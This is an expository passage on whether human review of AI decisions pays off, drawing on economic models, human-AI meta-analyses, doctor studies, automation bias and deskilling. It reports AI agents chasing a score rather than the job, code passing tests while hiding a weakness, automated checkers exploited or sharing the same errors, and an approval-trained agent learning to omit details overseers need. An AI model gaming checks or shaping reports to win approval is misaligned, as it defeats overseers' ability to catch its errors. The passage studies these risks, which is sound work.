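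Difficult work doesn't always fall in the risky zone. Catalini and colleagues give the examples of mathematical proofs and protein shapes, where people can confirm an answer without understanding how the machine found it. People have no comparable way to confirm a decision about who gets a treatment.

### What the model assumes and what it derives

The paper takes the wage, the checking budget and the growth of computing as given. It also assumes the form of both cost equations and assumes that automation deprives people of the practice that would make them good at checking.

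From this they prove that if computing power grows without limit, machines eventually do every task for less than people. They also prove that the share of work that is both automated and checked can never exceed the share that people can afford to check. Both proofs are short because the conclusions are close to the assumptions, which include computing power in the equation for automating a task but not in the equation for checking it. They also prove that people could check more if better monitoring tools made errors show up sooner, which would lower *t*, or if checkers were more experienced or budgets were bigger. Whether the gap grows therefore depends on how fast each quantity changes, which the proofs cannot determine.

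Hiring a more experienced checker lowers the cost of a check only if wages rise more slowly than experience. In one extension, Catalini and colleagues assume that wages rise faster, with the wage *w* proportional to experience *S* raised to a power *ζ* greater than 1. If *ζ* is 1.5, a checker with twice the experience charges about 41 per cent more for the same check, and if *ζ* is 0.5, about 29 per cent less. They conclude that expert checking gets more expensive in the fields that need the most expertise, but this depends on the value of *ζ*, which they assume rather than estimate.

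### Why a firm may gain from a check that it drops

With the first version of the insurer's software, the nurse's check cuts the error rate from 4 per cent to 2. If each error causes $5,000 of harm, and the insurer bears a tenth of it, her check costs $20 per decision and prevents $100 of expected harm, so it is well worth having. But it saves the insurer only $10, so dropping it leaves the insurer $10 better off per decision and its patients $90 worse off.

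Catalini and colleagues describe the same problem for a whole economy. They estimate the damage from unchecked work as

*X* = (1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*) × *N*,

where *N* is the amount of work that AI agents do, *s* is the share of it that people can reliably check, and *τ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well the agents' aims match what people want. With 1,000 units of work, 60 per cent of it checked and *τ* at 0.9, the damage is 40 units. The authors call this a "Trojan Horse" externality. (An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than whoever causes it.) One of their examples is a program that passes every test but contains a hidden security weakness. The firm that sold it has the money long before its customers discover the problem.

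In this account, a firm sets its checking budget to minimise the cost of checking plus ℓ*X*, where *X* is the damage and ℓ is the charge the firm actually faces for each unit of it. When ℓ is close to zero, the firm spends as little on checking as it can, but when ℓ is large, a firm that deploys more agents has more to lose and spends more on checking them. Widespread automation therefore need not drive out human checks if firms pay for the damage. How the law might make them pay affects whether people stay involved in decisions.

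They give another reason to expect too little checking. A firm that checks its AI carefully produces tools and knowledge that its competitors can use for free, so it bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. And if buyers can't tell carefully checked work from careless work, they won't pay extra for it, and careful sellers lose out.

That reasoning is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't hold in every model. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studied firms whose AI agents divide their computing power between useful work and chasing a score that the owner doesn't value, such as passing a test without doing the job. Owners can pay for verification, which is broader than having a person approve each decision and can include adding hidden tests. When every owner does so, the agents do more useful work, firms want more workers to go with it,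 and wages rise. Useful work then earns less than each owner expected, and the agents shift some computing power back to chasing the score. Because each owner ignores this effect on wages, owners can buy more verification than is good for society.

The result changes when the agents' misbehaviour might also cause a loss that hits every firm at once. Verification then has a benefit that no single owner takes into account, and this benefit may or may not outweigh the effect on wages. Pinter finds that in this case people are better off if all firms together move a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification. This is an argument for slower deployment with better checks, although firms don't always check too little. Both results are theoretical, and the paper's only attempt at realistic numbers relies on values suggested by language models.

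### Using AI to check AI

If human checks are too expensive, a firm can have a second AI system do the checking. Suppose the insurer buys one that costs 5 cents a claim and catches a tenth of the newer software's errors, cutting the error rate from 0.5 to 0.45 per cent. It is a worse checker than the nurse, but its break-even loss is $100, against $20,000 for her, and it adds almost no delay. It can also look at all 10,000 claims and pass the doubtful ones to her, so it may make her more useful instead of replacing her.

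In Catalini and colleagues' model, a firm pays for whichever check is cheaper, human or automated, and the automated one gets cheaper as computing grows. They expect firms to switch to automated checks, and they think this will go badly because a checking system built and trained much like the system it checks will tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose the insurer's older software gets 4 per cent of claims wrong, and an automated checker missed one error in ten when the insurer tested it on mistakes made by people. If the checker does as well on the software's mistakes, only 0.4 per cent of claims will go out with an error. But if it was trained on the same records as the software, it may make the same mistakes and miss eight in ten of the software's errors. The error rate is then 3.2 per cent, eight times what the insurer believes. A bad automated check can therefore do more damage than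 knowingly having no check, because the insurer might have kept the nurse had it known the true rate.

The model assumes, without measurement, that this penalty for shared mistakes is well above 1. The penalty presumably varies a great deal. A checker from a different developer, trained on different data, may share fewer of the first system's faults. A program that verifies each line of a mathematical proof shares almost none, because it applies fixed rules rather than judging whether the argument sounds right.

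Automated checks have other problems besides shared mistakes. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026) builds on earlier research which found that AI judges have biases that other systems can exploit, and that systems trained to pass a learned check can end up passing it without doing what it was meant to test.

Researchers have also proposed ways for AI to help human checkers rather than replace them. *READY or Not* mentions two, debate and amplification. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. In amplification, a person uses AI assistants to assess work that would be too hard to assess alone. If either works well, checking becomes easier and people can do more of it, but the person must still be able to tell a good argument from a merely convincing one.

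The insurer should test the checking system on errors that the first system really makes, with people establishing the right answers. This still requires some human checking, but far less than having a nurse review every claim.

### How competition puts pressure on checks

According to premise 4, organisations that keep a human check lose to those that drop it. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. They think AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions about investments, suppliers and the use of resources, and can work without tiring. Firms can also copy these systems, so a rival lender that relies on software alone can double its lending by buying more computing power. Investors prefer businesses that can grow this way, so the rival also finds it easier to raise money.

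Some of the rival's advantage comes from taxes and regulation rather than better decisions. A lender that employs a loan officer must pay payroll taxes and meet rules on wages and safety, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems face few equivalents. A government could shrink this part of the advantage by changing its taxes.

A firm that supervises its AI closely loses much of the speed it gained, like the bank that took two days to approve a loan while its rival paid out within a minute. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that close supervision would work at scale, because AI systems may do too much, too quickly, and in ways too complicated for people to follow.

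This forecast applies to some checks more than others. If a check saves the bank more than it costs, a rival that drops it will lose money on bad loans, and the bank that keeps it should win. A firm is at a competitive disadvantage when it keeps a check that costs it more than it saves, even if the check benefits others. The nurse's check, for example, was worth having for everyone except the insurer. In the simplest case, then, premise 4 adds no new reason to drop a check, but it means a firm can no longer keep an unprofitable one out of habit or conscience.

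Competition can also remove checks that pay for themselves, if the losses they prevent are large and rare. Suppose two banks each make 500 business loans a year, and only one checks them. It spends £200 checking each loan, which prevents a £1 million loss once in every thousand loans on average. The checks cost £100,000 a year and save an average of £500,000. But in about 61 per cent of years, no such loss would have occurred even without them. In each of those years the other bank reports £100,000 more profit, and its managers look better. The careful bank's shareholders may therefore replace its managers before the other bank suffers its first big loss.

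### Where competition puts little pressure on checks

The mechanism needs rivals, and it needs the check to put a firm at a real disadvantage against them. There are several conditions under which it has little force:

- **The firm pays for its own mistakes, and soon.** If the insurer had to cover the full $5,000 from each error, the nurse's check would save it $80 a claim, and a rival without nurses would have higher costs.
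- **Customers can recognise a checked decision and will pay for it.** Catalini and colleagues expect some firms to sell a guarantee along with the work, so that the customer buys a decision and a promise to pay if it is wrong. A firm that makes this promise has its own reason to check.
- **The decision isn't what customers are waiting for.** A mortgage approved in a minute is little use to a buyer whose lawyer and surveyor need six weeks. An officer who takes two days would not delay the purchase at all.
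- **The check is a small part of the price.** Few people would change hospitals to save $20 on an operation that costs $30,000.
- **Every competitor has to make the same check.** No bank gains on another by cutting a step that the law requires of them both, as long as the law is enforced and customers can't easily borrow from abroad.
- **The organisation has no close rivals.** A tax office or a court doesn't lose its public to a faster one. It can still drop checks to save money, but it can also keep them for years at a loss.

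The last condition doesn't protect governments in their dealings with one another. Catalini and colleagues describe two countries in an AI race, each of which values its own capability minus some multiple *ψ* of the other's. If making AI safer slows progress, a country that pauses to do so falls behind, and both end up with less safety than they would have chosen together. This result depends on both the rivalry and the slowdown. If *ψ* were zero, a careful country would still give up some of its own capability, but the other's lead wouldn't harm it. And if careful checking made AI systems more useful instead of slowing their development, a country wouldn't have to give up capability for safety. That could happen where a general or a minister refuses to rely on an unchecked system.

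## Does a human reviewer make the decision better?

Under the break-even rule, a human check is useful only if the software makes fewer errors with a reviewer than it does alone. Researchers have made that comparison in about 150 experiments since 2020. Psychologists were asking a similar question about experts and formulas long before that.

### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl collected about twenty studies in which a trained professional and a simple formula predicted the same thing, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The formula did at least as well in nearly all of them. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) made the same comparison across 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. In many studies the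 two were about equally accurate, and the experts were clearly better in at most one in six.

The best-known later comparison concerns bail. Judges in New York City decide whether people who have been arrested wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained a model on several hundred thousand of these cases. Nobody knows what the people in jail would have done if released, so the researchers made use of the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, though they see similar defendants. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released and let the model choose which of them to jail until it matched the strict judges' jailing rate. They already knew how everyone the model left free had behaved.

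"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" simulated replacing judges with a model in bail decisions. The model cut crime, which here mostly meant failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing as many people as the judges did. Alternatively, it could jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. The simulation did not include a judge who sees the model's score and then decides, which is how courts usually use such scores.

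*Can/should we automate most human decisions, pre-AGI?*, a forum post, uses this record to argue for automating decisions in general. It claims that people often worry a good deal and still make mediocre decisions, so a program that costs almost nothing could improve on them without being very accurate. The post has no data of its own, and it is about everyday choices, such as which job to take or what to order in a restaurant, as much as professional ones. It suggests starting with programs that only make recommendations.

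### Why consistency helps

Formulas succeed partly because they give the same file the same score every time. A loan officer may refuse an application on a Friday afternoon that he would have approved on Monday morning.

Inconsistency adds to error even when the officer's estimates are reasonable on average. The average squared error of a set of estimates is the square of their bias (how far off they are on average) plus their variance (how much they scatter around that average). If the officer's estimates of default risk are 3 percentage points too low on average and scatter with a standard deviation of 4 points, his average squared error is 3² + 4², or 25. A formula that is always exactly 4 points too low has a larger bias but a smaller average squared error of 16.

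In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each of 29 clinicians' diagnoses of patients from personality test results. The formula was usually more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It was based entirely on that clinician's judgments but left out their random inconsistency. Kleinberg and colleagues found something similar with bail, where a model trained only to predict judges' decisions made better decisions than the judges.

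The argument from consistency is weaker for language models, which can give different answers when a question is reworded or even repeated word for word. Consistency is also a disadvantage when the formula is wrong. If one officer misjudges an applicant, she can try another officer, but a bank that uses the same formula everywhere will refuse her at every branch.

### People, machines and the two together

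*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the review that Wilson and colleagues relied on, pools 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and people working with AI.

They report the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On a test where the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points. People with AI did considerably better than people without it (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

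That average combines two opposite results. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the review shows both patterns, using the same procedure for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
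| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Adding a person cut the AI's error rate from 27 per cent to 10 in the bird task, but raised it from 27 per cent to 31 in the hotel review task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong places.

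Comparing the human-machine combination with the better of the human or machine alone is a demanding test, because researchers know which was better only after seeing the results. A bank that has to choose beforehand might choose the wrong one. This matters less for premise 3, which concerns machines that already outperform people. The relevant figure for that case is −0.54.

The experiments in the 2024 review mostly used older AI, such as image classifiers, and they end only months after the release of GPT-4. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall gain or loss among its studies from 2022 and 2023, so there was some reason to think the losses might be fading.

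Later experiments still found a loss. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. In 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 54 experiments had also measured the AI alone, and in those, people with AI again did worse than the better of the people alone or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). When the researchers removed eight outlying experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20.

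AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 review. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions about which papers to include. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take a long time to appear, so most of the experiments it covers probably used models that developers have since replaced.

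### How the experiments are set up

In more than 95 per cent of the AI systems in the 2024 review, a person received the AI's answer and then made the final decision. Other arrangements may work better. The 2026 review found better combined results where people and AI split the work, for example by doing different sub-tasks. But those experiments may have differed in other ways, so splitting the work may not have caused the better results. In just three experiments in the 2024 review, the researchers assigned each part to the person or the AI beforehand. The average result was positive, but with only three experiments it could easily have been chance.

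Most experiments also give people little opportunity to learn when the AI is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether each answer was right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. In those conditions, the human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12). Without feedback, they did slightly worse (*g* = −0.17). Both estimates are compatible with no effect.

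The difference between experiments with and without feedback was larger where the AI also explained its answers. Explanations were associated with a gain when people received feedback (*g* = 0.30, again compatible with zero) and a clear loss when they did not (*g* = −0.31). A plausible reason is that explanations help only people who have learned from experience when the explanations are unreliable. Feedback varied only between experiments, so Berger and colleagues call for trials that vary it deliberately.

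If they are right, the average in the 2024 review understates the benefit of human review in jobs where the outcome is known quickly, but it may be about right where the outcome takes longer to learn, as in mortgage lending.

### Two studies of doctors

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 written multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After each answer, they saw the answer of an AI tool called CORA, with the textbook passages and guidelines it cited, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, and only one physician's accuracy fell.

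By the usual standard, then, the tool was a success. But the assisted physicians were no more accurate than CORA itself. The study's counts imply that CORA's own answers were right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent. The same counts show where the physicians gained and lost:

| | Errors |
|---|---|
| CORA alone | 92 |
| CORA's errors that a physician avoided | −31 |
| Physician wrong in the end although CORA was right | +67 |
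| Physicians with CORA | 128 |

In 61 of the 67 cases, the physician began with a wrong answer and did not accept CORA's correct one. Physicians caught a third of CORA's errors but still made the overall result worse. They avoided far more of its errors when its evidence looked weak. In the 48 decisions where the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 where no cited passage seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where one did.

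The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. It also used only questions for which CORA had rated the source material it found as sufficient, which probably made its results look better. However, CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model that a hospital can run on its own computers but that was well behind the best available. On a larger set of questions, the same tool did better with a stronger model.

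*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, which is a better test of whether AI helps doctors. The researchers assigned 84 physicians from 28 Chinese hospitals to search the internet either on their own or with the help of RaDaR, a language model trained on rare diseases. Each physician had five cases, and 76 physicians finished. Those with RaDaR diagnosed 49 per cent of cases correctly, against 28 per cent for the others, and took about the same time.

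The trial shows that physicians diagnose better with RaDaR, but because no case went to RaDaR alone, it leaves open whether physicians improve on RaDaR's own diagnoses. Only evidence that they do would be a reason to keep them as reviewers. Physicians with RaDaR also reported high confidence in 66 per cent of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27 per cent in the other group.

### Counting the same evidence twice

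*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why a person with good advice can do worse than the adviser. People often treat two opinions as independent when both rest on the same facts, a mistake known as correlation neglect.

Suppose one borrower in ten defaults, so the odds of default are 1 to 9. A loan officer notices that an applicant has missed a payment, which triples the odds to 3 to 9, a risk of 25 per cent. The software's estimate is also 25 per cent, but it is based on the same missed payment, so it gives him no new information. If he treats it as separate evidence, he triples the odds again, to 9 to 9, and concludes that the risk is 50 per cent, which is less accurate than the estimate he would have made without the software.

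In the model, a person and a machine each estimate an unknown quantity. The precision of a source of information is one divided by its variance, so more precise information is less noisy. Let *τ*₀ be the precision of what everybody knows beforehand, *τ*ₕ the precision of the person's own information and *τ*ₐ that of the machine's. The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the machine's information that the person already has. The expected squared errors are:

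- person alone: 1 / (*τ*₀ + *τ*ₕ)
- machine alone: 1 / (*τ*₀ + *τ*ₐ)
- person with machine: 1 / *T* + 2*λτ*ₐ / *T*², where *T* = *τ*₀ + *τ*ₕ + *τ*ₐ

If nothing overlapped, the assisted person's error would be 1 / *T*, which is lower than either of the other two errors. Overlap adds the second term, because the machine contributes less than it seems to and the person counts the shared part twice.

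Setting both *τ*₀ and *τ*ₕ to 1 gives the following errors, with the lowest in each case depending on the machine's precision and the overlap:

| Machine's precision | Person alone | Machine alone | Together, overlap 0.67 | Together, overlap 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.536 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.482 | 0.522 |
| 1.15 | 0.500 | 0.465 | 0.473 | 0.514 |

With a moderate overlap of 0.67, a weak machine makes the person slightly worse, because the double-counting outweighs the little new information the machine adds. When the machine's precision is between 0.68 and about 1.10, the two together do better than either alone. Above that range, the machine is somewhat better than the person and does best by itself.

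An overlap of 0.85 is severe, meaning that the assisted person is never the best choice, however good the machine is. Whichever of the two is more precise should work alone. With these values, overlap becomes severe at 0.75. The general formula for that boundary is ½ + *τ*ₕ / 2(*τ*₀ + *τ*ₕ), so people whose own information is more precise can tolerate more overlap. Below an overlap of one half, even a weak machine helps the person, but the machine alone is still the best choice once it is precise enough.

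Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is ultimately unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. The model supports premise 3 without counting the reviewer's wages, and including them would make the machine alone the better choice sooner.

But the result depends on the person misjudging how much their information overlaps with the machine's. A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would always improve the decision, however precise the machine became. So would a person whose information did not overlap with the machine's at all, since the penalty would be zero. A bank might therefore do better to have its officer ask the applicant about her delivery contract than reread the file the software has already processed.

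Another assumption in the model is that the overlap stays the same as AI improves. The paper argues that a better system draws more information from the same records, so the proportion that people already know hardly changes. Giving AI new kinds of information, such as a recording of the interview, could change it. Nobody has yet measured the overlap in a real profession, and the paper lists this as future work. As evidence that experts combine information badly, the paper cites a 2023 radiology experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances.

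### New situations

Someone who wants to keep reviewers could object that experiments mostly use ordinary cases, whereas people are most useful in situations unlike those in the machine's training data. For example, a reviewer can notice that a form makes no sense because the town has just flooded.

In 2021, Liu and colleagues tested whether people help an AI with unfamiliar cases, using three difficult tasks and cases chosen to differ from the training data. *Confirmation bias* reports that people working with the AI still did no better than the AI alone. This result counts against the objection that people help with such cases, but the study used an older kind of AI, and three tasks cannot represent every kind of unexpected case.

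Chanda and colleagues tested CORA on questions from case reports published after its underlying models had finished training. It answered 62 per cent correctly with one version of Llama 4 and 80 per cent with GPT-5, the strongest model they tested. They did not give physicians these questions, so there is no human score for comparison.

Rare cases are different from new ones, because a machine may have been trained on descriptions of thousands of diseases that a doctor will never see. Before getting any help, physicians in the RaDaR trial diagnosed only about 12 per cent of their cases correctly. Chen and colleagues also examined the records of 113 patients who turned out to have rare diseases. RaDaR could list up to ten possible diagnoses at each visit. In 61 per cent of cases, its list included the right disease at least one visit before doctors first suspected it, and in another 26 per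 cent at the same visit.

But every one of those patients had a rare disease, so the comparison doesn't measure how often RaDaR would suggest a rare disease for someone with an ordinary illness. Nearly 2,000 rare diseases were also missing from its training data. Even so, the results cast doubt on the assumption that people are better whenever a case is unusual.

### Outcomes that nobody records

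A machine can look better than a person when researchers measure only part of what the person was trying to do. A judge may release a defendant who is likely to miss a hearing, because in jail he would lose his job and his children would have no carer. In a study that counts only missed hearings, the release looks like an error.

Kleinberg and colleagues responded to the objection by checking other outcomes. Their model could also reduce violent crime while reducing racial disparities in who went to jail. This is a good response to critics concerned with outcomes that appear in the records, but not to those concerned about the children, because the court did not record what happened to them.

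Exam questions avoid the problem, since everyone accepts the answer key, but they leave out much of a doctor's work. Vaccaro and colleagues note a further problem with reviews that pool many experiments, which put speed, accuracy and creative quality on a single scale even though a gain in one may be worth far more than a gain in another.

An accuracy experiment cannot settle whether a reviewer improves a decision when people disagree about what a good result would be, as they do about taking a child away from its parents. It also cannot show that a machine decides better than a person, so in these cases the objection weakens premise 1 as much as premise 3.

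### Rare and costly errors

An average score counts all errors equally, but a reviewer might be worth having even if they prevent only one disaster in a thousand decisions. In the CORA study, physicians removed 31 errors and added 67. If the removed errors would have been, on average, more than about 2.2 times as harmful to patients as the added ones, patients would have been better off with the physicians despite the lower score. The study did not weigh errors by harm, so this remains possible.

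Theory also gives a reason to expect people to help in rare cases. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 per cent of the patients who have it and wrongly flag 1 per cent of those who don't. If only one of them assesses a patient, a flag means a 6.5 per cent chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83 per cent, so together they can find a disease that neither could have diagnosed with confidence alone. Most of this benefit is lost if both are reading the same X-ray.

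None of these studies measured whether human reviewers catch the AI's rare, disastrous errors often enough to make up for the mistakes the reviewers introduce. Experiments of this size could hardly do so. If a system makes a disastrous error once in every 1,000 decisions, a study with 736 decisions has nearly an even chance of containing none. Observing 30 such errors would take about 30,000 decisions.

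Researchers could avoid this problem by planting known errors among ordinary cases, as the bank could do with its loan officer. They would also have to count the correct decisions that reviewers overturn, and estimate how often real errors occur and how much harm each one does.

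## How reviewers lose attention and skill

Most experiments on human review last a single session, so they measure reviewers who are new to the system. A loan officer may check the same software's decisions for years. If the software is nearly always right, he pays less attention and approves faster, and he gets less practice at judging loans himself. By the time a bad decision reaches him, he may be worse at spotting it than when he started. In the break-even rule, his error rate *r* rises towards *p*, the error rate of the software alone. He still clicks "approve" on every loan, so the bank's records look the same as before.

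### Bainbridge's irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Automation does the routine work and leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Taking over requires skills that fade while the machine does the work. Machines also tend to fail in unusual conditions, so the operator may need more skill than before.

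She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. However, firms that buy such systems usually hope to spend less on staff.

### From correct answers to quick approval

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. The loan officer makes an error of commission if he follows a wrong recommendation, such as one to refuse a loan over a missed payment when the applicant had paid. He makes an error of omission if he overlooks a forged payslip because the software raised no alert.

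Reviewers can lose both attention and skill through the sensible habit of relying on software that is usually right. If the software is wrong once in 200 loans and a full check takes ten minutes, a reviewer has to work for about 33 hours to find one error. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) discusses a survey of 319 office workers in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. The survey can't establish which caused the other.

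Some of the most detailed figures on quick approval come from Claude Code, a program made by the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs computer code. The program asks for the user's permission before it runs certain commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. They reject 39 per cent of the plans the program proposes, so they are willing to refuse some things. But most commands are harmless, so even a careful user might approve 97 per cent of them.

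Anthropic therefore ran a test with planted errors. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them coding work. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. At a refusal rate of 17 per cent, users have to answer about 5,900 prompts for each dangerous command they stop. At 5 per cent, they have to answer 20,000. Each prompt takes the same effort, so stopping a dangerous command takes more than three times as much work at the lower rate.

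These numbers have limitations. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when each tester saw the command, and testers who click quickly may have reached 50 prompts sooner. The company was also explaining why it would replace most of these prompts with an automated check, so a poor human result supported its case. Even so, a refusal rate of 13.6 per cent is very low for commands that Anthropic chose because they were clearly dangerous.

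Some users had already given up checking. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the permission prompts altogether.

### Why AI agents are hard to oversee

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make Bainbridge's problem worse. Suppose the bank gives the van loan application to an agent, which collects the woman's statements, looks up the van's price, queries a credit database and drafts an offer. The loan officer has to approve the next step at several points. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which people who face one prompt after another stop paying attention to what they approve.

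Besides the prompts, the officer could read the agent's notes on its reasoning, the list of tools it used, and the messages between its parts. But the agent produces all this faster than he can read it, and he can't make sense of any of it without remembering the plan and the earlier steps. As he shifts from doing the work to reading about it, he loses what researchers call situation awareness, an understanding of what the system is doing and what state it is in. When he then gets a prompt to release £20,000, he has to recover that understanding in a few seconds or approve without it.

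Overseers take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault, which is when human review would help.

Poor approvals can also affect the next version of the agent, because developers often train and evaluate their systems on users' reactions. Suppose the agent writes two summaries of an application. One mentions that the woman's delivery contract ends in March. The other leaves this out and is easier to read, so a tired officer approves it faster. If the developer counts quick approval as success, the next version will leave out more such details, even if nobody intends it to, and the officer will have even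 less reason to stop and think. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 910 dangerous commands, and a system trained to win approval would have learned that all 910 were good.

Mitchell and colleagues sum up their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". In their position paper, they draw on other people's studies and present the training loop as a risk rather than something they have observed. A developer can break the loop by checking approvals against an independent measure of whether the action was right.

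They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned to use search engines with some scepticism. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the task is still running, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The difference between the two tools is real, but finding out whether people adapt anyway would take studies that follow the same overseers for months or years.

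### Cognitive surrender

Fatigue and volume can't explain every case of uncritical approval. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and plenty of opportunity to check the answers. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

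In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and a tempting wrong answer to the others. Those who could consult it did so on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 93 per cent of the time if it was right and 80 per cent if it was wrong.

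People working alone solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71 per cent when it was set to give correct answers and 32 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 against 65 for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an article from their university, Nave contrasts it with using a calculator, where the person hands over the arithmetic but stays in charge of the reasoning. A person who surrenders treats the whole decision as their own without noticing that the machine made it. Automation bias is a narrower idea because it refers to particular errors rather than a general habit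 of not thinking. The two ideas predict much the same behaviour in a puzzle experiment.

Surrender can be a reasonable policy. On these figures, the chatbot would have to be right only about 36 per cent of the time for people to do as well with it as without it. But a bank pays a reviewer to catch the software's mistakes, and when the chatbot was wrong, people who consulted it rejected its answer only one time in five. Some of them may have consulted it because they couldn't solve the puzzle, which would make them poor judges of its answer.

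The extra confidence also matters because a reviewer who feels unsure can ask for more information. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they could earn money for accuracy. The study's AI was designed to be wrong almost always, so the effect might be larger or smaller with a system that is usually right.

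These experiments are too short to show a habit forming. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that supported their own deliberation. When the system later gave bad advice, those who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The article argues for a change in policy and gives no figures for these findings.

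### Evidence on deskilling

Deskilling is more serious than inattention, because a reviewer can start paying attention again but can't use a skill he has lost, even when he tries.

The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some dates but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

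| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Doctors' detection rate without the software fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In the last row, doctors found more with the software on than off in the second period, but no more than they had found without it in the first. If the software lowered their unaided performance, a trial that compares "on" with "off" days will exaggerate its benefit.

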